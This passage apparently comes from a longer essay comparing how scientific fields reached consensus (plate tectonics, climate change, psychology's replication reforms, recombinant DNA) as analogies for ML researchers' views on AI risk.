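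In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea. Hess suggested that new ocean floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans, spreads outwards and eventually sinks at deep trenches. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and Lawrence Morley in Canada, independently worked out how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed direction many times, so if the floor spreads from a ridge, the rock on each side should carry matching stripes of normal and reversed magnetism. The width of the stripes should also match the timing of the reversals:

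spreading rate = distance from the ridge ÷ age of the reversal

If a reversal from 780,000 years ago appears 16 kilometres from the ridge, the seafloor has moved about 2 centimetres a year on that side. That rate should then predict where earlier reversals appear, which a theory invented only to explain the stripes would have struggled to do.

Two journals rejected Morley's paper in 1963, while Vine and Matthews published theirs that year. Much of the data needed to test the prediction already existed, because the US Office of Naval Research had paid for surveys of the sea floor for military purposes since the Second World War. By 1966 British and American scientists had confirmed it. In 1967 and 1968 Jason Morgan, and separately Daniel McKenzie and Robert Parker, showed that the movements matched those of a few rigid plates turning on a sphere. Their theory, plate tectonics, explained earthquakes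 and mountain building as well as drift.

Opinion then changed quickly. In April 1967 Science News, in an article excerpted in *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*, described geologists as split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet consider it proof. Trefil estimates that the field changed its view in less than five years once the new data came in. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) says plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in a dozen years. These estimates start at different points, and both fit Oreskes's account, in which plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the Earth sciences by the early 1970s. In a survey that Matthew Nitecki and colleagues published in 1978, a large majority of geologists considered plate tectonics at least fairly well established.

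The kind of evidence partly explains this speed. Rock magnetism had required geologists to trust an unfamiliar technique, but they could see the symmetry of the stripes on a chart. The theory had also made a risky prediction before anyone checked it. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be a specific forecast of dangerous behaviour, published in advance, that sceptical researchers could test for themselves. It would still be less direct evidence of a coming catastrophe than the stripes were of a moving sea floor.

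### Did geologists change their minds or retire?

The shift was too fast for Planck's principle to explain most of it. If careers last about 40 years and a field stays the same size, roughly an eighth of its members leave in five years. Even if everyone who left had rejected drift and every newcomer accepted it, acceptance would have risen by only 12.5 percentage points. Many working geologists must have changed their minds. Le Pichon, for example, had opposed sea-floor spreading, but within two years of accepting it he had co-written several papers that helped establish plate tectonics, according to Scientific American.

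Some scientists never accepted continental drift. The astronomer and geophysicist Harold Jeffreys kept his mathematical objections even as the contrary evidence mounted. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics “holds lessons for today’s debates about human-induced climate change”* (2013) describes an essay in which Oreskes uses Jeffreys as an example of how a field can reach consensus without convincing every eminent member.

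Planck's principle may fit the preceding decades better. Oreskes argues that between the 1920s and the 1960s, Earth scientists loosened or abandoned the commitments behind the rejection of drift. Most of Wegener's original opponents retired or died in the same period. Nobody has measured how much of the change came from new scientists and how much from existing ones reconsidering, but a generation that had not opposed Wegener may have found the sea-floor evidence easier to accept.

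In most direct tests, age has mattered less than Planck thought. Peter Messeri (1988) studied Earth scientists who were active in the 1960s and found that older ones tended to accept plate tectonics sooner. This may be because supporting a controversial theory is less risky for a scientist with an established reputation.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) studied how British scientists received Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, using the views each scientist published in the ten years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. According to Nintil, a blog about science and economics, 50 of 67 scientists had accepted evolution by the end of that period. Those who accepted it were 39.6 years old on average and those who still rejected it were 48.1, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. Among those who accepted it, older scientists took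 no longer than younger ones. Fischer, in *Max Planck on innovation and age*, gives the sample as 78 scientists but agrees that age was a poor predictor.

Nintil also describes a broader study that gives Planck's claim more support. It covered 28 scientific controversies between 1543 and the 1960s and almost 4,000 scientists. Those younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea. The correlation between age and support varied greatly, from −0.50 for Freud's psychoanalysis to +0.09 for an attempt to defend an older view of life, so the average is little help in predicting any particular dispute.

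Being open to new ideas does not help if the idea is wrong. Polywater, a supposed new form of water that attracted serious research in the 1960s, turned out to be contaminated ordinary water. Diamond found that young scientists were no more likely than older ones to accept it. If younger ML researchers turn out to be more worried about AI, as one of Shah's commenters expected, their age will not be evidence for or against their view.

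### What happens when a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of Planck's principle that does not depend on age. They listed 12,935 elite life scientists, selected for large grants, highly cited papers, patents or major honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

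For each of the 452 scientists, the team collected papers that the scientist had published as last author in the final five years of life. In the life sciences, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory. An algorithm then used titles, abstracts and subject keywords to find other papers on nearly the same topic. The team treated each resulting group of papers as a subfield, for a total of 3,076. For comparison, it built 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who were still alive.

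The analysis compared how many papers appeared in each subfield before and after the death, using a model of this form:

expected papers per year = exp(*b*₁ × After + *b*₂ × After × Lost + other terms)

"After" is 1 in the years following the death and 0 before it. Each comparison subfield has the same date of death as the subfield it was matched with. "Lost" is 1 if the subfield's own star died. The other terms control for the calendar year, the subfield's age and its permanent characteristics. The effect of losing a star is 100 × (exp(*b*₂) − 1) percent, so the estimate of −0.232 for the star's collaborators means a fall of 20.7%.

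| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By people who had written papers with the star | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% | +38% |
| All papers | +5.2% (too imprecise to rule out no change) |

The effects grew over time, and after five years the additional papers from non-collaborators had made up for the loss from collaborators. Most of these additional papers came from researchers who entered from other fields and drew on different earlier work. The deaths seem to have caused these changes, since the two sets of subfields had followed similar paths until then, and the pattern also appeared when stars died suddenly.

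Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control over grants or journals to keep people out. Fewer than 1% of the stars sat on a panel that reviewed grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The team thinks outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader in the field. Even after a star died, fewer people entered subfields where the star's close collaborators controlled funding or publication.

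The study measures who publishes, which doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, and the newcomers mostly added to existing ideas instead of overturning them. The researchers also warn against applying the results to sciences with a different structure. Still, if ML researchers defer to eminent colleagues in a similar way, that could raise or lower concern about AI risk, because Hinton and Bengio are alarmed while LeCun is not, and a student might hesitate to contradict any of the three.

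### From the carbon dioxide record to the Charney report

The idea of global warming began as a theoretical prediction. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide in the air increased, but many scientists expected the oceans to absorb most of what people emitted. In March 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide continuously on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and within a few years his measurements showed that the concentration was rising. The annual average was 316 parts per million in 1959 and almost 425 in 2024.

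The record established that the gas was accumulating, but not how dangerous this was. That depends on climate sensitivity, the amount by which the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. If *S* is the sensitivity and the concentration rises from *C*₀ to *C*, then

eventual warming ≈ *S* × log₂(*C* ÷ *C*₀)

In July 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, to assess the evidence. They met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and relied heavily on computer models from two research teams. The Charney report put *S* at about 3°C, with a probable range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. If carbon dioxide rises from its pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million to 425, that estimate implies eventual warming of about 1.8°C from carbon dioxide alone, with a probable range of 0.9°C to 2.7°C.

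The group had no clear evidence that the predicted warming had started. In the foreword, the meteorologist Verner Suomi pointed out that the oceans could delay it for decades, and warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". People who worry about AI make much the same argument, but the physics behind the climate models was much better established than any theory of how advanced AI will behave. Long before anyone built a climate model, laboratory measurements had shown how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

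Nine people reached the report's central estimate of 3°C in five days. In 2021 the main international assessment still gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Four decades of work had halved the width of the range and greatly increased confidence in it.

Some climate scientists in the 1970s did not expect warming, and some newspapers and magazines reported fears of a new ice age. Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck (2008) later reviewed papers from 1965 to 1979 and found 44 that predicted warming, 20 that were neutral and 7 that predicted cooling. Most of the relevant papers therefore predicted warming even before the Charney report, but only a small share of Earth scientists had written them.

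### The IPCC's reports

In 1988 two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review what scientists knew. Volunteer scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The process repeats every five to eight years, so the reports show how confident the reviewers were at each date that people were warming the climate.

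| Year | Conclusion about human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | the warming so far could be largely natural, and clear detection is unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | greenhouse gases are likely to have caused most of the warming of the past 50 years (over 66% probability) |
| 2007 | the same is very likely (over 90%) |
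| 2013 | human influence is extremely likely to be the dominant cause of recent warming (over 95%) |
| 2021 | human influence is unequivocal |

These changes reflect longer temperature records and better methods of separating human from natural causes. They do not directly record scientists' opinions, because the authors had to agree on wording that hundreds of reviewers and government delegates would accept. Many scientists were more convinced than the reports suggested. In 1991, a year after the IPCC had said clear detection was a decade away, Gallup found that 66% of a sample of American meteorologists and geophysicists thought human-induced warming was already happening.

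### When most climate scientists agreed

Stephen Farnsworth and Robert Lichter (2012) reported a later survey of the same two scientific societies that repeated some of Gallup's questions. Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch surveyed climate scientists from several countries three times between 1996 and 2008.

| Statement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Human-induced warming is happening (Gallup; Farnsworth and Lichter) | 66% (1991) | 84% (2007) |
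| Current evidence substantiates it (Gallup; Farnsworth and Lichter) | 41% (1991) | 74% (2007) |
| Climate change is mostly caused by people (Bray and von Storch) | 40% (1996), 53% (2003) | 84% (2008) |

When a majority formed depends on the question, as it does in surveys about AI. Most scientists in Gallup's sample believed in human-induced warming by 1991, but fewer than half thought the evidence had established it. A majority did not accept the stricter claim that people were the main cause until around 2003. Part of the jump between 2003 and 2008 may be due to new wording, since the 2008 survey also asked about climate change in the near future. The field took between 33 and 45 years to reach a majority counting from Keeling's first measurements, or between 12 and 24 counting from the Charney report.

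Reviews of the literature show even stronger agreement. Oreskes (2004) read 928 abstracts on global climate change published between 1993 and 2003 and found none that rejected the view that people were causing recent warming. John Cook and colleagues (2013) classified 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97% of the rest agreed that people were causing it. Papers that take no position may treat the matter as settled or may be about something else, so a count of abstracts is weaker evidence of what scientists believe than a survey.

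*Clouding climate science* (Light, Theis et al., 2021) describes a clear consensus on global warming and a vocal minority of scientists who still challenge it, some with support from conservative foundations. As with the AI safety grants, the funding does not show that their arguments are wrong.

Agreement was also weaker among people whose profession depended on extracting minerals and fuels. Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman (2009) asked more than 3,000 Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. About 82% said yes, including 75 of the 77 who specialised in climate and mostly published on it. Among economic geologists, who study deposits of useful minerals and fuels, only 47% said yes. They had less expertise in climate, and they may also have had more to lose from accepting the result.

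The climate case is seriously limited as a guide to machine learning because climate scientists study a danger that other people's work causes, so accepting it did not require them to stop or restrict their own research. ML researchers have the technical expertise to study the danger, but they also build the systems that could cause it. Economic geologists may be the better comparison when considering whether work should stop until a danger has been dealt with.

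### What the climate consensus cost

The research behind the consensus was expensive. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that federal spending on climate science had risen from $1.31 billion in 1993 to $1.98 billion in 2004. If spending rose steadily, it totaled about $20 billion over those twelve years in the United States alone. Even the 1993 figure, unadjusted for inflation, is about ten times philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024.

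Very little of this money was spent on persuading scientists. Much of it paid for satellites and other instruments that would have been useful whatever they showed about human influence on the climate. The Navy's sea-floor surveys were also expensive and also produced evidence that convinced scientists, but their sponsors had no interest in Wegener's theory of continental drift.

The assessments took less money but a great deal of unpaid time. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors from 66 countries, cited more than 14,000 publications and received about 78,000 comments from reviewers. If each author gave a quarter of their working time for three years, writing it took about 175 years of full-time work, not counting reviewers or the hundreds of people who contributed shorter passages. The IPCC has also published volumes on the effects of climate change and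 on ways to limit it.

Nobody knows how many scientists changed their minds because of an IPCC report. The reports probably mattered more to people outside a given field, who could not follow the original papers, and to governments that needed a summary they had helped approve.

### Measuring consensus from citations

Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman's *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) measures agreement using citations, so the result doesn't depend on who replies to a survey or how someone interprets each paper's abstract. It treats papers as points in a network and citations as the links between them. When scientists disagree, they tend to cite papers on their own side, so the network separates into clusters. As agreement forms, the clusters become less distinct, which The Conversation describes as the network becoming less "clumpy".

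The usual measure of this is modularity. For a network of *m* links that an algorithm has divided into communities,

*Q* = Σ [*L* ÷ *m* − (*d* ÷ 2*m*)²]

The sum runs over the communities. *L* is the number of links inside a community, and *d* is the number of link ends attached to its papers, so the second term is the share of links that would fall inside it by chance. Suppose a literature has two camps of equal size. If 90% of links stay within a camp, *Q* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If only half do, *Q* is 0, because the camps no longer affect who cites whom. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) explain that a literature shows consensus when its modularity falls to a low level and stays there.

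According to a summary on Grantome, Shwed and Bearman tried the method on six questions that scientists now consider settled, including whether smoking or coffee causes cancer. They then applied it to two questions that were still contested, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) distinguished several patterns. Climate research followed a spiral, in which scientists quickly turned recent answers into new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical and kept returning to the same questions. Research on vaccines and autism was flat, because scientists were responding to outside criticism of little scientific relevance.

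The smoking case shows that a real danger can remain disputed after strong evidence appears. Large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but the US Surgeon General did not formally conclude that smoking was a cause until 1964. A researcher reading the divided literature of the 1950s could easily have concluded that the evidence was weak because scientists still disagreed.

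Researchers eventually rejected an early alarm about coffee and cancer. In 1981 Brian MacMahon and colleagues at Harvard compared 369 patients who had pancreatic cancer with 644 who did not, and found that coffee drinkers were considerably more likely to have it. But many patients in the comparison group had digestive disorders and may have cut down on coffee because of them, which would have made coffee look dangerous even if it was harmless. Most later studies did not find the link. In 1991 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed coffee as a possible cause of bladder cancer, but it withdrew that classification in 2016 after reviewing more than 1,000 studies.

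Modularity falls in the same way whichever side wins, so someone has to read the papers to learn that smoking causes cancer and coffee apparently doesn't. Similarly, adams and Light distinguish agreement from correctness. They applied the method to research on the children of same-sex parents and found that a consensus had formed early this century that these children fare no differently from others. As with coffee, the field decided that a feared harm was not real.

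The main dispute about the method concerns critical citations. Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark argued that the method is of little use unless it distinguishes approving citations from critical ones. Shwed and Bearman replied that experts would then have to judge each citation, and that they had designed the method to avoid relying on experts who might be biased. But without the distinction, a literature full of mutual criticism could still look more united than it is.

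Specialisation causes the opposite error, because a change in how researchers organise their work can look like a change in what they believe. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* followed two decades of HIV/AIDS research by linking papers that cited the same earlier work. Modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008, but researchers could have been specialising without disagreeing more. It also fell sharply around 1999, when the journals began labelling papers by discipline. Modularity depends partly on the number of communities in a network, so it can change even when researchers' beliefs don't.

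Applying the method to AI risk would be harder still, because it works only if both sides publish in the literature it covers. People who thought coffee was safe had a reason to study coffee and cancer, since a negative result was worth publishing. ML researchers who think extinction is implausible usually work on something else and write nothing about extinction. A network of the few papers on controlling untrustworthy systems or deception by AI might show very little division, but most of the field would be missing from it.

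## How psychology responded to its replication failures

The replication crisis is the discovery, mostly since 2011, that many published results in psychology do not recur when other researchers repeat the studies. Psychologists who accepted this had to change their own research, whereas climate scientists could accept global warming without changing how they worked. Psychology is therefore the closer comparison for ML researchers. Reformers in psychology ran a campaign to change the field's habits, and much of what it cost is publicly known.

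### How ordinary research produced false findings

Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. This works only if the researcher runs a single test chosen in advance. For someone who runs *k* independent tests and reports whichever one succeeds,

chance of a false positive = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

If there is no real effect, a researcher who runs five independent tests at the 5% significance threshold has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Dropping inconvenient participants, comparing subgroups, or collecting data until the result becomes significant also raises that chance. *A registered report survey of open research practices in psychology* (Silverstein, 2024) places these "questionable research practices" in a grey area short of fraud, and says they may reflect norms the field had long accepted.

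Selective publication makes the problem worse, because journals prefer significant results and researchers often don't submit the rest. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. If all the true ideas and 23% of the false ones produce significant results, journals receive 100 real findings and about 200 false ones. Even if nobody invents any data, about two-thirds of the published results are then wrong.

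Methodologists had described most of this decades earlier. Theodore Sterling (1959) found that 97% of articles using significance tests in four psychology journals reported a significant main result, and he suspected that negative results were going unpublished. Jacob Cohen (1962) calculated that studies in one leading journal had about an even chance, on average, of detecting a medium-sized effect. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer (1989) repeated the calculation for that journal's successor, using articles published 24 years after the ones Cohen studied, and found that the chance had not improved.

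### The events of 2011 and 2012

In March 2011 a leading journal published nine experiments by the Cornell psychologist Daryl Bem that seemed to show people sensing the future. In one, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen would hide an erotic picture. The computer chose the curtain only after they guessed, and they were right 53% of the time. Bem had used the field's normal methods, so readers had to believe in precognition or doubt the methods. Three other psychologists repeated one of the experiments and found no effect. The journal did not publish replications, so it declined to consider their paper.

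That September, Tilburg University suspended Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist, for inventing data. Investigators eventually found fraud in 55 of Stapel's papers. They also criticised the colleagues, reviewers and editors who had let implausible results through.

Later in 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn published "False-Positive Psychology". They simulated four common research choices, such as measuring two outcomes instead of one, and found that together these raised the false positive rate from 5% to 61%. They also ran a real experiment and, by reporting only the analysis that worked, got the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made students nearly a year and a half younger.

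A survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2012) then found that such choices were common. Of more than 2,000 American psychologists, about two-thirds admitted that they had not reported every outcome they measured in a study. More than half had looked at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

The statistical argument was not new, so something else must explain why psychologists listened this time. Sterling and Cohen had described a weakness in the average paper, and readers could assume their own papers didn't have it. Simmons and colleagues described choices that most readers had made themselves, and Bem had just shown where those choices could lead. This fits Shah's expectation that a striking event or an excellent paper would start a shift. Psychology had both within a year, after correct warnings had long gone unheeded without either.

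### The Reproducibility Project

In November 2011 Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, started a project to measure the problem by repeating published studies. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes how 270 contributors completed 100 replications of studies from articles published in three important journals in 2008. Coordinators released the articles in small batches so that teams could not search the whole set for easy targets. A team normally repeated the last experiment in an article. It asked the original authors for their materials and comments, and registered its plan publicly before collecting data. Another analyst then reproduced each team's analysis.

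Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, the same share Sterling had found half a century earlier. Only 36% of the replications produced significant results. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. In cognitive psychology, 21 of 42 significant results replicated, compared with 14 of 55 in social psychology.

Even if all 97 significant results had been accurate, some replications would have failed by chance. The replications had an average 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original study had reported, so about 89 of the results should have recurred, but only 35 did. Some of the failed replications may have missed real effects that were much smaller than first reported.

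Other definitions of success gave different rates. The replication teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. Combining the original and new data left 68% of the effects statistically significant, but that figure holds only if the original results were unbiased, which was in dispute.

### Was the crisis overstated?

Some eminent psychologists resented the effort. In 2014 Daniel Gilbert of Harvard University called people who repeated colleagues' experiments "shameless little bullies". Two years later Gilbert, Gary King, Stephen Pettigrew and Timothy Wilson published a more substantial criticism in *Science*, arguing that the project's data were consistent with psychology being quite reliable.

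They complained mainly that the articles were not a random sample of psychology, that a single replication attempt often fails by chance, and that many replications departed from the original methods, for instance by using participants from another country. They also pointed out that replications succeeded about 60% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, and 15% of the time otherwise.

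Members of the project replied that this comparison was only a correlation, since authors who doubted their own finding might have been less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. They added that the data justified neither optimism nor pessimism about psychology as a whole.

Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2020) tested the complaint about methods. They revised the plans for ten replications that the original researchers had criticised, and sent the revisions to experts for review. Several laboratories then ran both versions, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study. The median effect was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Flaws in the replication plans and small samples therefore explain little of the failure to replicate in those ten cases.

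The complaint about sampling is harder to answer. The project covered one year of three journals and mostly avoided studies that needed brain scanners or unusual participants. Its result is good evidence that prominent social and cognitive psychology had a serious problem, but the 36% figure is not an estimate of how much of psychology is true.

### What the campaign cost

Nosek had proposed several of the campaign's ideas to American public funders in 2007 and 2008, but they turned them all down. The events of 2011 and 2012 helped bring in a private donor. John Arnold, a retired hedge fund manager, noticed a news story about a Yale psychologist whose work had failed to replicate, and worried about what this meant for his foundation, which wanted to fund evidence-based social programmes. Nosek hoped for roughly $50,000 a year to employ one researcher. Instead, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation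 gave $5.25 million to launch the Center for Open Science, a non-profit in Virginia, in 2013. It later added $7.5 million over two years (Center for Open Science, 2016).

The Center for Open Science builds free software for sharing data and registering research plans, runs replication projects, and lobbies journals and funders to change their rules. *Center For Open Science*, ProPublica's summary of the Center's tax filings, shows that it spent $0.7 million in 2013 and $8.8 million in 2024. The Center's *Our Sponsors* lists its grants for the years in between.

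| Year | Center's spending | Grants from the Arnolds |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $2.0 million | $2.3 million |
| 2015 | $4.6 million | $1.9 million |
| 2016 | $5.8 million | $6.1 million |
| 2017 | $6.9 million | $6.2 million |
| 2018 | $5.8 million | $4.4 million |
| 2019 | $5.1 million | $2.6 million |

The Arnolds' grants in these six years came to $23.5 million, more than three-quarters of what the Center spent. The US military research agency DARPA provided about $4.6 million. From 2013 to 2024 the Center spent $66.9 million, a little over half of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. Even this total overstates the cost of reforming psychology, because the Center works across all the sciences.

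The Reproducibility Project was cheap. Finishing it took about $250,000 of the first Arnold grant, or $2,500 per completed replication. The money paid for one full-time coordinator, later two, and small grants to the teams. In the summer of 2014 the project seemed unlikely to get much beyond 30 replications, but the coordinators pushed it to 100.

Volunteers did most of the work. Nobody published a count of their hours, but if each of the 270 contributors gave 100, the total would be 27,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. At $50 an hour, that time would have cost $1.35 million, more than five times the grant. Researchers still volunteer for such projects. The Center for Open Science's *Strengthening the Foundations for Trustworthy, Open Research* (2025) reports that 54 people are conducting replications for a project on health behaviour and another 68 are reviewing or editing.

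### What psychologists came to believe

Researchers can agree that there is a crisis without agreeing on a remedy. In a 2016 *Nature* survey of 1,576 scientists, 52% said there was a significant reproducibility crisis and another 38% said there was a slight one. The respondents came from many sciences and chose to take part, so the figures are only a rough guide to psychologists' views.

The evidence on remedies is better. In *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023) surveyed psychologists, economists, political scientists and sociologists who had published in leading journals, along with doctoral students in those fields at highly ranked North American departments. As of 2020, 88% of respondents supported posting data or code online, and 58% supported preregistration, in which researchers file a plan before collecting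 data.

By 2020, nine years after Bem's paper, a majority of this elite group supported the main reforms. That is within the ten years Shah allowed, but nobody had asked the same people the same questions earlier, and many scientists probably favoured sharing data before the crisis. The evidence that opinion changed is stronger for preregistration, which few psychologists used before 2013.

### What they did in their papers

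For *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* (2024), Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen articles from all psychology journals in 2022 and another 200 from the 50 most prominent. They counted data or a plan as available only if they could open it without writing to anyone. An earlier study by some of the same researchers provides the comparison.

| Share of articles with | All journals, 2014–17 | All journals, 2022 | Prominent journals, 2022 |
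|---|---|---|---|
| A preregistered plan | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Raw data | 2% | 14% | 16% |
| Analysis scripts | 1% | 8.5% | 14% |
| Research materials | 10% | 16% | 19% |
| A conflict-of-interest statement | 39% | 76% | 73% |

Among empirical articles by psychologists at universities in Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Luxembourg, the share linking to a preregistration rose from 5% in 2020 to 12% in 2023. Social and personality psychology is far ahead of the rest of the field. *The struggle to make transparency mainstream* (Brohmer and Hoffmann, 2025) cites journal data that put the preregistration rate in that subfield at about 40%. Social psychologists had seen the most replications fail, which may have made them more willing to change.

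Registered reports go further by having a journal review the plan and accept the paper before anyone collects data, so the result cannot affect whether the paper appears. *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports* (2018) counted 91 journals that had adopted the format by February 2018. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* put the number at 278 by July 2023, still a tiny share of all journals. Journal Metrics, a website about publishing, put it at over 300 in 2026. *Nature* introduced the format in 2023, mainly for research on the mind and behaviour, and in May 2026 extended it to every discipline it publishes, according to Academic Jobs' *Nature Expands Registered Reports to All Disciplines for Greater Transparency*.

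The registered report format seems to make a large difference. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of registered reports in psychology, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose the format for ideas they doubt, but that selection would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

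### Why support exceeds practice

Part of the gap arises because the survey counts researchers who have ever preregistered, while studies of journals count preregistered papers. *Open science practices in five leading journals in the organizational sciences* reports that about half of the psychologists surveyed by Ferguson and colleagues had preregistered at least once. If every psychologist preregistered a random 7% of their papers, 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰) would have done it at least once after ten papers. Half of a field can therefore have tried preregistration even if few of its published papers are preregistered.

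That can't be the whole explanation, because Ferguson and colleagues also found that most people who had adopted a practice had used it in their latest project. Their sample came from elite journals and departments, which probably explains more of the difference. Yet even in prominent journals, only 14% of articles had a preregistered plan that readers could open.

Individual researchers also bear most of the burden of reform. Preparing data for others to use takes time, and a psychologist who commits to one analysis in advance is less likely to get the significant result that most journals prefer. The benefit goes mainly to other people, who can trust the literature more. A researcher may therefore want everyone to preregister but hesitate to go first, just as an AI company may want a slower race but not want to slow down alone.

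Survey respondents also underestimated how many others in their discipline supported these practices, especially preregistration. Ferguson and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect the elite sample, since respondents may have had less prominent colleagues in mind. If researchers do underestimate support, publishing the survey results could encourage some people to change.

In other cases, authors only appeared to be open. Of the 200 articles from all journals in 2022, 93 said their data were available, but Hardwicke and colleagues could obtain the data for only 28. Most of the others offered them "upon request", and earlier studies had found that authors often ignore or refuse such requests. Preregistration has a similar weakness. In a study of 27 preregistered articles in *Psychological Science*, which Hardwicke and colleagues cite, 25 departed from the plan and only one of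 those disclosed every departure.

Some of the gap is reasonable. Psychologists can't always publish interviews with patients, and preregistering a plan is less useful for exploratory work. Around two-fifths of Ferguson's respondents did not clearly support preregistration, so they were not being hypocritical if they didn't preregister their own studies.

### Which levers changed practice

Journal rules have the best evidence behind them. *Cognition* began requiring authors to share data in March 2015. Hardwicke and others (2018) found that the share of its articles stating that data were available rose from 25% before the policy to 78% after it. The share of those datasets that other people could reuse rose from 22% to 62%. The study had no comparison journal, but general trends in psychology were too slow to explain changes that large.

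Rewards have had mixed results. *Psychological Science* began awarding badges for open data in 2014, and the share of its articles reporting open data rose from under 3% to 39% by the first half of 2015. The John Templeton Foundation's *Opening Open Science* describes a later mailing in which every study from the journal had a badge. Researchers who already wanted to share their data may have sent their papers there. In a randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, badges had no noticeable effect. The Center also offered $1,000 each to up to 1,000 researchers who preregistered a study and published it. The prize drew attention to preregistration, but it is unknown how many winners would have preregistered anyway.

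Most psychology journals have not used their power. Hardwicke and colleagues cite a review of 90 psychology journals, most of which had no explicit policy on several of these practices. More than 5,000 journals and organisations have endorsed the Center's guidelines on openness, but many do not follow them closely. Statements on funding and conflicts of interest, which take an author a few minutes to write, were among the most common practices in the 2022 articles. NeurIPS had the same experience with its impact statements.

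Funders' rules are harder to judge. The US National Institutes of Health began requiring most applicants to submit a plan for sharing data in January 2023, too late to affect the articles from 2022. Evidence from medicine is encouraging. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by one of the Institutes. The share of trials that showed a benefit from the treatment fell from 57% before 2000, when researchers began having to register their main outcome in advance, to 8% afterwards. Other things changed in the same period, including the treatments themselves, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

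Training students has had disappointing results so far. Brohmer and Hoffmann examined 379 studies in 91 doctoral theses from two psychology departments in German-speaking countries between 2018 and 2022. Openness increased modestly, but the department with stronger habits of open research did not differ significantly from the other. Former students' own attitudes, and how feasible they had found the practices, were better predictors of their behavior than encouragement from supervisors or colleagues. Two departments are too few to rule out that training helps. But Ferguson and colleagues found little sign that newcomers were more supportive than published authors, so waiting for newcomers to replace older researchers would probably not be enough to close the gap.

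Persuasion seems to have mattered mainly because it made rules possible. Nosek's strategy for reform was to make a practice possible, then easy, normal and rewarding, and only then to require it. In 2014, when prominent psychologists were still denouncing replication, editors who demanded preregistration would probably have met widespread resistance. Ten years later, *Psychological Science* began requiring authors to make their data, materials and analysis scripts public unless they could justify an exemption.

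An ML conference could make similar demands for safety tests, since reviewers can check whether a test exists and repeat it. A rule about extinction risk would be much harder to write, because an editor who can open a data file has no comparable way to tell whether an author has thought seriously about losing control of AI.

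## Biologists' alarms over recombinant DNA and mirror life

Biologists have twice restricted their own research because of dangers that nobody had observed, whereas psychologists reformed their methods after the failures were in print. Biologists' first alarm, in the 1970s, was about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genes from different organisms. The second became public in December 2024 and is about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known living things. Each time, a small group persuaded many of the leading scientists in its field within about three years.

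### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the human gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and phoned Berg to object that if the bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might spread cancer genes. Berg asked colleagues, found that nobody could rule this out, and postponed the experiment.

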